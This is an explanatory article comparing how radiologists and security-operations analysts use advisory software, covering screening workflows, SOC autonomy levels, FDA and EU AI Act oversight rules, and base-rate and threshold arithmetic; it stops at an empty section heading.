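# Human-AI teaming in medical diagnosis and security monitoring: systems that advise while people decide

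## Diagnosis and security monitoring: what the machine reports and what the person decides

In medical diagnosis and security monitoring, human-AI teaming means that software looks for signs of disease or attack and a person, such as a radiologist, nurse, airport screener or security analyst, decides what to do about them. The software, called an advisory system, reports a finding, a score or a recommendation. Each flag it raises for a person to examine is an alert. Hospitals use advisory systems to read scans and to watch for patients who are getting worse. Many companies and universities use them in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems, examines alerts and responds to attacks. Much of the work in hospitals and SOCs is triage, which means sorting cases by urgency or deciding which need a closer look.

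Researchers in both fields want to know whether the person and the software together decide better than either would alone. The answer depends a good deal on the information available to each.

### A mammogram

Norway's national screening programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years to have their breasts X-rayed from two angles. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) report that two radiologists independently score the images from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy). If either gives a 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

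Transpara, a commercial neural network trained on past mammograms, marks suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium) and soft-tissue lesions on each image. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* covers a screening programme in which radiologists read the images with the software's findings in view and decided themselves whether to recall each patient.

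A radiologist can compare a mammogram with one from two years earlier to check whether a cluster of calcifications has changed. Version 1.7.1 of the Transpara software does not use earlier examinations, according to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*. Martiniussen and colleagues ran two other programs on old Norwegian mammograms and selected examinations that both programs had placed in the top 5% for risk, although the original radiologists had called them normal and no cancer appeared in up to six years of follow-up. In most of them, the programs had marked only calcifications. Two experienced radiologists then reviewed 120 of these examinations. With the woman's earlier mammograms available, they rated 56 of 60 normal. Without them, they rated 35 of 60 normal and nearly all the rest "probably benign", a score that is enough in the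 Norwegian routine to send a case to the consensus meeting. These figures do not measure accuracy, because the reviewers knew that none of the women had cancer and the two sets of 60 were different women, but they suggest that a "normal" verdict can depend in good part on comparison with older images.

If the radiologist wrongly clears the woman, her cancer grows until symptoms or the next screening round reveal it. A needless recall causes her weeks of anxiety, uses clinic time, and makes her less likely to attend later rounds. Even a correct detection can do harm, since some of the cancers that screening finds would never have troubled her.

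### A login

When an employee's account signs in from a new city, Entra ID Protection, a Microsoft service that scores sign-ins to workplace accounts, compares the sign-in's network address, location, device and browser with the account's history. One of its many detections, "Unfamiliar sign-in properties", flags a sign-in when these details do not match the history. Another, "Atypical travel", flags two sign-ins from distant places when at least one place may be unusual for the user, taking into account the travel time between them. This second detection ignores some obvious false alarms, such as places that colleagues regularly sign in from, and first needs 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes sooner, to learn a new user's habits. The analyst receives the name of the detection, a risk level and the details of the sign-in.

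The analyst can't tell from this whether the employee is at a conference in that city. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risk therefore recommends looking for an innocent explanation, such as a known trip, a company VPN (a private connection that can make traffic appear to come from elsewhere), or a registered device. The analyst can also ask the employee, though preferably not by email, because an attacker may control the mailbox.

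The analyst then chooses among several verdicts. Confirming a compromise leads to a password reset or a block on the account. Confirming the sign-in as safe marks the software's assessment as wrong, and similar sign-ins should no longer count as risky. Dismissing the risk means that the software correctly detected suspicious behaviour but the behaviour was harmless, as when a company has hired testers to attack its own systems. The software continues to flag such behaviour. An analyst who marks an intruder's sign-in as safe therefore lets the intruder in and makes the next such sign-in less likely to raise an alert.

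Stolen credentials are a common threat. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reviewed reports of 227 successful attacks over twenty years at an American supercomputing centre and found that attackers most often got in through a valid user's account. A false alarm mostly takes up analysts' time. Investigating one high-severity alert takes them 10 to 20 minutes, according to *SherAgent* (2026), which presents a language-model tool for such investigations. If the analyst acts on the false alarm, an employee is also locked out of an account. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, reports that most SOCs are wary of automatic responses because they fear this kind of disruption.

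### The main kinds of advisory system

Software that marks a mammogram is an example of image detection, and similar programs analyze chest X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides. Other medical systems combine data from the patient's record, such as pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, into a score for the chance that the patient will, for example, develop sepsis or need intensive care. Detection and prediction results can look alike on a screen. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examines ProFound AI, a mammography product that reports both a case score, for confidence that the image shows a cancer now, and a risk score, for the probability of a diagnosis within two years. The risk score also draws on age and regional incidence. A radiologist can check a case score against a spot on the image but has much less to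 check a forecast against. Language models, the newest type of medical system, suggest diagnoses from a written description of the patient or draft a report for a radiologist to edit.

In security, the oldest method is the signature rule, which raises an alert whenever activity matches a stored pattern, regardless of context. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer whose product name apparently contained the words "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use. Every sale of the product set off an alarm. Anomaly detection instead flags departures from a learned or stated pattern of normal activity, as in the login case.

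Language-model assistants help analysts investigate after an alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one built inside a university security operations centre (SOC). Given a ticket, it searches the logs, looks up the reputation of outside addresses, traces the device to its owner and drafts a report. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them, and the analyst decides what to file. *CORTEX* (2025) splits similar work among several language-model agents modelled on the roles in a human team. In physical security, software outlines a possible knife or explosive on the X-ray image of a bag, or flags a possible weapon on a person at an entrance, and a guard or screener decides whether to search.

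Some systems filter or sort cases before anyone looks at them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 publications and describes filtering as the first of four stages. Software removes alerts that are probably harmless before analysts see them, so in effect it makes the decision on those alerts. Software had a more limited role in MASAI, a large Swedish breast-screening trial, where its risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram, according to Lund University.

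### Terms for accuracy and for reliance

The Norwegian programme's figures for 2017 to 2021 illustrate the basic measures. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition or attack is present. Screening found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and another 1.8 per 1,000 came to light between rounds, so the base rate was about 8 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the reader or the software detects, here 6.2 out of 8, or 78%. Security papers call this "recall", but in screening a recall is a request to come back for tests. The programme recalled 33 women per 1,000, of whom about 27 had no cancer. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that are wrongly flagged, here 27 of the 992 without cancer, or just under 3%. Positive predictive value ("precision" in security papers) is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 6.2 out of 33, or 19%. It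 is this low despite a false-alarm rate of only 3% because the base rate is low, as a later section explains.

Base rates also vary from site to site. The assistant at the university SOC repeatedly gave no firm verdict on alerts about connections through a public tunnelling service. Analysts closed 15 of these as harmless because students there routinely set up such tunnels. Banstola and colleagues write that this base rate "lives in the analyst's head".

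The threshold is the score above which a system raises an alert. Martiniussen and colleagues set it to flag the top 5% of scores, and slightly under 90% of the flagged mammograms showed no cancer. Buyers can often change the threshold, and the program in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, offers several. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women.

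Three further terms describe what people do with the output. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or missing something it failed to flag, when other evidence was available. For example, a doctor might accept a heart monitor's mistaken printed diagnosis even though the tracing points to a different one, or a radiologist might miss a visible tumour because the software didn't mark it.

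Under-reliance is giving a machine's correct output less weight than its accuracy deserves. The first version of the university's assistant presented its lookups as text, which analysts would not accept even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. They accepted the results once the software attached screenshots of the original pages. Whether their distrust was a mistake is debatable, because a language model can invent a lookup result, and an analyst who sees only text cannot tell an invented result from a real one without repeating the lookup. The definition assumes that someone knows how accurate the machine is, but the user often does not know this when deciding.

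Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. In *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, a position paper in favour of collaboration, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite studies of written patient cases in which mixed groups of people and language models did better than groups of only people or only models. They attribute this to people and models tending to make different mistakes. They also cite a hospital study in which biased AI advice made physicians less accurate.

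### Why compare the two fields

Radiologists and SOC analysts both spend most of their day on cases that turn out to be nothing. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the supercomputing centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, and Yang and colleagues could tie 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, to successful attacks. The comparable figure in screening is the share of flagged mammograms that show cancer, a little over one in ten. Norway's 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations is not comparable because it is a share of all mammograms, flagged or not. One attack can also raise many alerts. A single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101, apparently nearly all of the 1,114. An analyst can therefore overlook most of the alerts from one attack and still catch it, whereas a mammogram is usually the only chance in two years to find a woman's cancer.

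Time is short in both diagnosis and security monitoring. Breast radiologists are scarce, and in one experiment that *ESR Essentials* cites, they spent about two and a half minutes on each case. The supercomputing centre's nine-person SOC still had about 13,800 alerts a day after automatic blocking. At ten minutes each, they would take about 2,300 hours of work a day, so the team can't be examining them all carefully. Experience doesn't always help either, since over half of the 596 alerts sampled in *SherAgent* had no precedent.

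In both fields, one kind of error can also be more serious than the other. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) starts from this point for security, where a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation have unequal consequences. The fields can differ in who bears those consequences. In screening, the woman suffers from either error. Practitioners at SOCs that monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts pass on doubtful alarms as a precaution, partly for fear of fines or of looking incompetent, to customers who then have to deal with them.

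The biggest difference between the two fields is that attackers adapt. They constantly change network addresses and domain names, so signatures that rely on these become outdated. Tumours do not change in response to the software, although a program that worked well can do worse with a new scanner or a different group of patients. Attackers can also escape the monitor entirely. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records, 4 could not be detected from the network alerts.

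Doctors usually find out eventually whether a diagnosis was right. Further tests settle most recalls, and a tissue sample confirms any cancer. Missed cancers tend to be found later as interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) define in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* as those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Security analysts, by contrast, may never learn what happened. Yang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 24% of the alerts and allow that some may be attacks that the SOC missed. Even after a confirmed break-in, 22% of the reports did not establish how the attacker got in.

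Security also has a large class of alerts, which practitioners call benign triggers, that are neither right nor wrong in the medical sense. The rule correctly matches something, such as an outdated version of Java, that the organisation has a legitimate reason to tolerate. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts at the supercomputing centre. They also account for most of the "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper, which comes from an analyst's remark about false positives. A published false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes benign triggers.

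Finally, clinicians hold licences that a regulator can withdraw, while SOC analysts generally don't need a licence. The university SOC relied mainly on students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. A student who closes a ticket there still signs the report and answers for the verdict, whatever the assistant recommended.

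## How workflows and rules leave the decision to a person

A student who closes a ticket at the university SOC is responsible for the verdict, but the record does not show how much the student decided. That depends on when the software's output appeared, which alerts reached the queue, and what would have happened if the student had done nothing. Hospitals and SOCs settle most of this when they design the workflow. American and European law now affects some of these designs, mostly in medicine.

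### Five ways to read a scan with software

A hospital that buys a program for marking mammograms can put it to work in at least five ways.

The oldest arrangement uses the software as a second reader. The radiologist examines the images unaided and forms a view, then switches on the software's marks, rechecks any marked spots they had passed over, and makes the final decision. Under the strict version, radiologists may add a finding because of a mark but may not drop one because the software left it unmarked. This arrangement protects the radiologist's first impression, but it requires a second pass over every case, and a radiologist in a hurry may switch the marks on early.

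In side-by-side reading, also called concurrent reading, the software's marks and score are on the screen from the start, so the radiologist needs only one pass. But because the radiologist never judges the case without the software, the hospital has no record of what they would have concluded alone and can't easily tell whether the software changed the verdict.

Software can also change only the order in which radiologists read scans. It analyses each scan on arrival and moves those with a likely bleed or tumour to the top of the worklist. A radiologist still reads every scan, sometimes seeing only a priority flag from the software. Mistakes cause delays, because a patient whose bleed the software missed waits behind patients whose scans it wrongly promoted. These delays matter a great deal in an emergency department but much less in screening, where women wait days for a result anyway.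 Sorting can become a form of deciding, though, as in the MASAI trial, where the risk score determined how many radiologists read each scan.

Where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, the software can replace one of them. The remaining radiologist reads without seeing the software's output, and a software score above the threshold counts as the other vote for recall. If there is at least one vote for recall, the case goes to a consensus meeting, where people review the images and both opinions. If there is none, the woman receives a normal result. The software can't clear her by itself, because the radiologist's vote alone is enough to send the case to the meeting, but no second person checks her images for anything the radiologist may have missed.

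The last arrangement is a safety net. The radiologist reads unaided and enters a verdict, and usually nothing more happens. If the verdict is "normal" but the software's score is very high, a message outlining the suspicious spot appears before the case closes. The radiologist looks again and may keep the original verdict. Because the message comes after the verdict, it can't influence the first reading. It doesn't reduce needless recalls unless the designers add a similar message for women whom the radiologist recalls despite a very low score. The score that triggers the message matters because a low threshold would interrupt radiologists all day.

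Screening programmes can combine these arrangements, and researchers have tried several of them in working clinics, with results that a later section covers.

### From log to response in a SOC

In all five arrangements, at least one person looks at every scan. No SOC could have a person look at every event. Large companies collect tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports that Ndichu and colleagues cite.

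In the first stage, collection, firewalls, laptops, servers and sign-in services send records of their activity to a central store, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system. In the next stage, scoring, hundreds or thousands of detection rules, along with anomaly-detection models, check the events and raise alerts. People influence these stages only beforehand, by choosing what to record, writing the rules and setting the thresholds.

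The alert then joins a queue, unless a filter removes it first. In triage, a junior (Tier 1) analyst sees the name of the rule, a severity level and some details, and either closes the alert or passes it on. A Tier 2 analyst gathers related logs and works out what happened and how far it spread. Tier 3 analysts adjust the detection rules and hunt for attacks that the alerts did not reveal.

The response is a change to the network, such as blocking an address, locking an account or cutting off an infected laptop. Many SOCs script these steps in playbooks, which run on a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform. A playbook can pause for approval. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that starts isolating a machine as soon as it detects malware, but waits for an analyst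 to confirm before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. A false alarm that cuts off a bank's main database does more harm than one that cuts off an employee's laptop for an hour, because the bank can't run for long without the database. However, an intruder on the critical server can keep working until the analyst answers.

Approval points of this kind guard against disruptive actions. Closing an alert disrupts nothing, so it is easy to let software do it without approval, but a SOC can miss an attack by closing the wrong one.

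### Modes and levels of autonomy

Chhetri and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways for software and analysts to share this work, and Ndichu and colleagues adopt the scheme in their survey. In automation, the software settles routine alerts alone. In augmentation, the software passes an alert to an analyst when its confidence is low, and the analyst decides with its output as an aid. In collaboration, the two work together on alerts that neither can settle alone, such as signs of a new kind of attack. The analyst proposes explanations, and the software searches for evidence.

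In the automation mode, the software sends an alert to an analyst only if its confidence is low, so a confident mistake never reaches one. Such mistakes are common enough to matter, because modern neural networks tend to assign high probabilities even to wrong answers, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) notes for medical imaging.

Mohsin and colleagues propose a finer scale for SOCs, modelled on the levels of driving automation. Each level covers a range of autonomy scores between 0 (none) and 1 (full).

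| Level | What the software does | What the analyst does | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stores the logs | Reviews logs, connects events and responds by hand | about 0 |
| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends steps | Reviews severe alerts and approves the recommended actions | 0.2–0.4 |
| 2 | Runs routine steps and prepares responses | Approves or rejects critical actions | 0.4–0.6 |
| 3 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines | Supervises, and steps in when the software flags uncertainty or a new kind of attack | 0.7–0.8 |
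| 4 | Hunts for threats, contains attacks, starts recovery and updates its own detection models | Audits decisions and sets policy | 0.9–1.0 |

The important step is from Level 2, where a critical action waits until an analyst approves it, to Level 3, where the software acts and the analyst has to notice a mistake in order to stop or undo it. From Level 3 up, the software is no longer advisory for the tasks it handles. One SOC can use different levels for different tasks. For example, the framework gives high autonomy to blocking a known malicious address and low autonomy to investigating an attack through a previously unknown software flaw.

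A formula links the level to the task:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the software, all between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of how explainable the software is, how well it has performed and how certain its outputs are.

If a task's complexity and risk are both 0.9 and each has a weight of 0.5, autonomy is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 (Level 1) when trust is 0.2, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.775 (Level 3) when trust is 0.75. Trust alone can therefore move a very risky task from a level where the analyst approves the actions to one where the software acts. When trust is 1, the formula gives full autonomy whatever the risk. That seems wrong for tasks where one rare mistake would be disastrous, because a good record over a few months is weak evidence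 about rare mistakes.

The formula is more useful as a list of factors that should matter than as a way to calculate a level. Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with a language-model assistant in a simulated network, but this illustration can't show whether the formula picks the right level for a task.

### How the right to decide loses its force

The same framework defines human involvement as 1 − A, so the analyst controls whatever the software does not. In practice, many alerts get no decision from either. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, or about 3,000, because they had too much to do.

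Ndichu and colleagues call the share of alerts that get no decision the uninvestigated rate, and treat a high rate as a sign of alert fatigue. Overloaded analysts also write blanket suppression rules, which hide a whole class of alerts, and skim the queue by severity, so the tool's severity label in effect determines which alerts anyone reads. A trained filter hides alerts more selectively, but the analyst has no more say over which ones it hides. The survey recommends judging such a filter by how much it shortens the queue at a fixed rate of missed attacks. It also recommends testing the filter on alerts from a later period than the training alerts, because attackers change their methods.

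A nurse is better able than a security analyst to notice a problem when no alert appears. If a patient's deterioration score stays below the threshold, the nurse can still see the patient, who may look ill. An analyst usually has nothing to notice when a security alert is suppressed.

Software may also close a case before a person sees it. At Levels 2 and 3 of the proposed scale, it dismisses alerts it classifies as false positives. Mohsin and colleagues want analysts to stay involved in these dismissals, but checking them all would cancel the time saved. Checking a sample can show that a filter makes frequent mistakes, but it catches few rare events. If software closes 10,000 alerts in a day and one is a real attack, an analyst who reviews 100 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it.

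Defaults matter even when a case is sent to a person. If a playbook requests approval at three in the morning to isolate a server and nobody answers, it either goes ahead after a set time or does nothing, and whoever wrote the playbook has made the decision. A default can also be the choice that takes less effort. If accepting the software's verdict takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, tired people will probably accept more often. Gitau recommends interfaces that make disagreement easy and an explicit, documented confirmation before a recommendation enters the medical record, although confirming can also become a habit.

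Time limits similarly weaken the decision. Gitau considers software that classifies plasma cells in bone marrow samples to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Gitau argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the software seems authoritative. Pathologists who examine bone marrow face all three conditions.

The way the software displays its result can make the problem worse. The criteria for myeloma include having at least 10% clonal plasma cells, so a few borderline cells can affect the diagnosis. Suppose the software rates one cell 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be a different type. If it displays only "plasma cell", the pathologist won't know there was a decision to make. Gitau also expects pathologists who leave routine cells to the software to lose some of the skill they need to catch its mistakes.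 These are arguments, not experimental results, but experiments can vary the conditions they describe.

### The US test for decision-support software

In the United States, diagnostic software normally counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on the limits of that exemption. A version of 6 January 2026 replaced the one from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and the FDA (2026) replaced that version with the current text on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can use it to see how the agency interprets the law.

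Software is exempt only if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
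4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion rules out all software that analyses mammograms, X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides, heart tracings or the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A single blood glucose result, however, is ordinary medical information. The agency may choose not to regulate a program that drafts a report and a recommended diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, but the program is a device if it also analyses the image to produce those findings.

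Software fails the third criterion if it directs or replaces the clinician's judgment. Exempt software could previously offer only a list of recommendations, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, one program might recommend a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and another might name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

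This change spares clinicians from lists padded with implausible options. But the software has to work out that the alternatives are improbable, and a clinician who sees only one diagnosis has less reason to think of a second. The guidance relies on the clinician to review, revise and finalise the output.

The fourth criterion protects the clinician's judgment most directly. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of what the software is for, what data it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and which patients' data they used. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted data. The recommendation covers proprietary software too. The agency also warns against information overload and wants the most relevant information first.

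Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion regardless of what information it displays, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The guidance adds that urgency worsens automation bias. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events may therefore not face enforcement, while one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device. By the same reasoning, a ward alert that calls for immediate treatment of a deteriorating patient would also be a device.

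The fourth criterion is only a condition for avoiding device regulation, so it does a limited amount for clinicians who use regulated devices. A mammography program is a device even if it explains its marks well, and the criterion neither requires it to explain them nor forbids a device from reaching a diagnosis alone. The agency judges such products under its other device rules. The criterion also concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to review, not whether they review it in a busy clinic, although the agency notes that some developers may need to test usability.

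### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, such as certain uses in law enforcement. Or it can be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. Most diagnostic software qualifies in the second way, because the EU's medical device regulation requires such an assessment.

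The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of a consolidated text from July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

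Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally allows a system to act without a person making the decision, provided someone can monitor, override and stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watch list. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two-person rule need not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

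Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, because a radiologist who knows about the bias may still have a full worklist to finish. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no limit on caseload or reading time, and does not require anyone to measure how often users catch a wrong output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, the companies that develop the systems, and argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time to think, but the article doesn't specify how much.

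None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems for the uses listed in Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. Systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

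Even then, the effect in hospitals may be gradual. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the vendor may keep selling new copies of the unchanged model. Vendors who revise their software often will lose this exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

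The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit certain requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own legislation protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems are covered and what the limits are, so it is not yet settled how much of Article 14 will apply to a mammography program.

The same amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems that serve only efficiency or convenience. A vendor might argue that this excludes software that only sorts a worklist. That argument fails if a malfunction would endanger health, and it is irrelevant if the software is itself a medical device.

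### Which security systems the rules cover

Neither set of rules covers the ordinary work of a SOC. The US test applies only to medical software. The FDA says, for example, that software that analyses retinal images to control access to a building is not a medical device.

In the EU, the areas in Annex III include biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement, and migration and border control, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A service that scores logins or an assistant that investigates alerts comes closest to critical infrastructure. That category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems intended exclusively for cybersecurity. To fall within the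 category, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Software that looks for intruders in a power company's network would therefore fall outside Article 14, although a missed intruder could cut off the electricity. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, so this exclusion may change in the final version.

A vendor of a tool that watches employees for signs of theft or sabotage could not easily argue that the tool only prepares a human decision. Annex III covers employment, including the monitoring of workers' behaviour, and Cuatrecasas reports that the draft interprets this area broadly. Under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III.

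The rules also differ across physical security systems. Software that picks faces out of a crowd falls under Article 14 and its two-person check. Software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, as when an employee unlocks a laptop with their face, is outside the biometric category. A scanner that looks for weapons at a stadium entrance also seems to be outside it, since it recognises objects rather than people.

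Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, does not apply directly to airport baggage scanners because they come under EU aviation security law, which is listed in Section B of Annex I. The European Union expects to add corresponding requirements to the laws in that section eventually. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

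One lighter duty does apply to SOC software. Since July 2026, the amended Article 4 has required developers of AI systems and the organisations that use them to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the system is high-risk, though they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

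## When advice can improve a decision: the arithmetic

Anyone who acts on alerts needs to know how likely an alert is to be right. That likelihood depends on both the software's accuracy and the base rate.

### Base rates

Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of 10,000 women screened, 60 have cancer, and the software flags 54 of them. It also flags 994 of the 9,940 women without cancer. Only 54 of the 1,048 flagged women have cancer, so the positive predictive value is about 5%.

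A network monitor can have much lower error rates than the mammography program and still produce a smaller share of real alerts. Suppose 10 in every million events belong to an attack, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For every million events, it flags about 10 attack events and 1,000 harmless ones, so about 1% of its alerts are real. The share is this low because attack events are 600 times rarer than cancers, while the monitor's false-alarm rate is only a hundred times lower than the mammography program's.

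The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an alert should change one's mind. It is 9 for the mammography program and 990 for the monitor. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, lowering the false-alarm rate can usually improve the ratio more than raising sensitivity can. Perfect sensitivity would raise the mammography program's positive predictive value only from 5.2% to 5.7%, while halving its false alarms would raise it to 9.8%.

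Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log records a day and two attacks, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring such alarms even with enough time to check them all, and cited security lore that the best time to get past an ordinary electronic alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the staff lax.

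Axelsson assumed these numbers rather than measuring them, and they apply to single records. If an attack leaves ten records and the detector has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one 97% of the time. A designer can therefore use a stricter threshold than the figures for single records would justify. But records from one attack tend to resemble each other, so a detector that can't recognise the technique may miss all ten.

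In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was so common in research and so rare in working networks. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training data, but an anomaly detector has to find attacks unlike any in that data. Ordinary traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common and mostly harmless, so an analyst still has to work out whether each event the detector flags matters. Mistakes also do more harm than they do in a shop, which loses very little by recommending the wrong book. A mammography program has an easier task in one respect, because its developers can train it on thousands of confirmed cancers.

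An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful, because the next check starts from a higher probability that something is wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and flags from both raise it to 83.1%. The second figure holds only if their errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely to wrongly flag a healthy patient the system has flagged than any other healthy patient.

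### Where to set the threshold

Whether a 5% chance of cancer justifies a recall depends on the costs of the two errors. If M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, acting on a case with probability p is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the radiologist should recall any woman whose probability of cancer is above 1/51, or about 2%. Byun and Wilder use the same kind of rule in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), where a researcher should run an experiment if its probability of success is at least its cost divided by the payoff.

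This 2% should be compared with the chance of cancer in the least suspicious flagged cases, not with the positive predictive value, which is an average over all flagged cases. Suppose a lower threshold raises the mammography program's sensitivity from 90% to 93% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%. Among 10,000 women, the program then finds about 1.8 more cancers and causes 497 more false alarms, or roughly 276 for each extra cancer. The positive predictive value falls to 3.6%, still above 2%, but the change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 276 times as bad as a false alarm.

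The right threshold also depends on the action that follows. A second look at an image is far less of a burden than a recall, so software that only prompts a second look should have a lower threshold than the radiologist uses to recall a patient.

In a SOC, a false alarm does more harm when the analysts are busy. At 15 minutes each, the monitor's 1,010 alerts per million events would take about 250 hours to investigate. That may cost less than a successful attack, but if a million events arrive every day, the SOC needs about 30 analysts. In a smaller team, every false alarm also takes time that could have gone to another alert. The practical threshold then depends on how many alerts the analysts have time to investigate, and the cost formula is more useful for deciding whether to hire. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead analyses policies that set how long to wait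 before responding, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Waiting can bring more evidence, but it also gives a real intruder more time.

### Two judges and their disagreements

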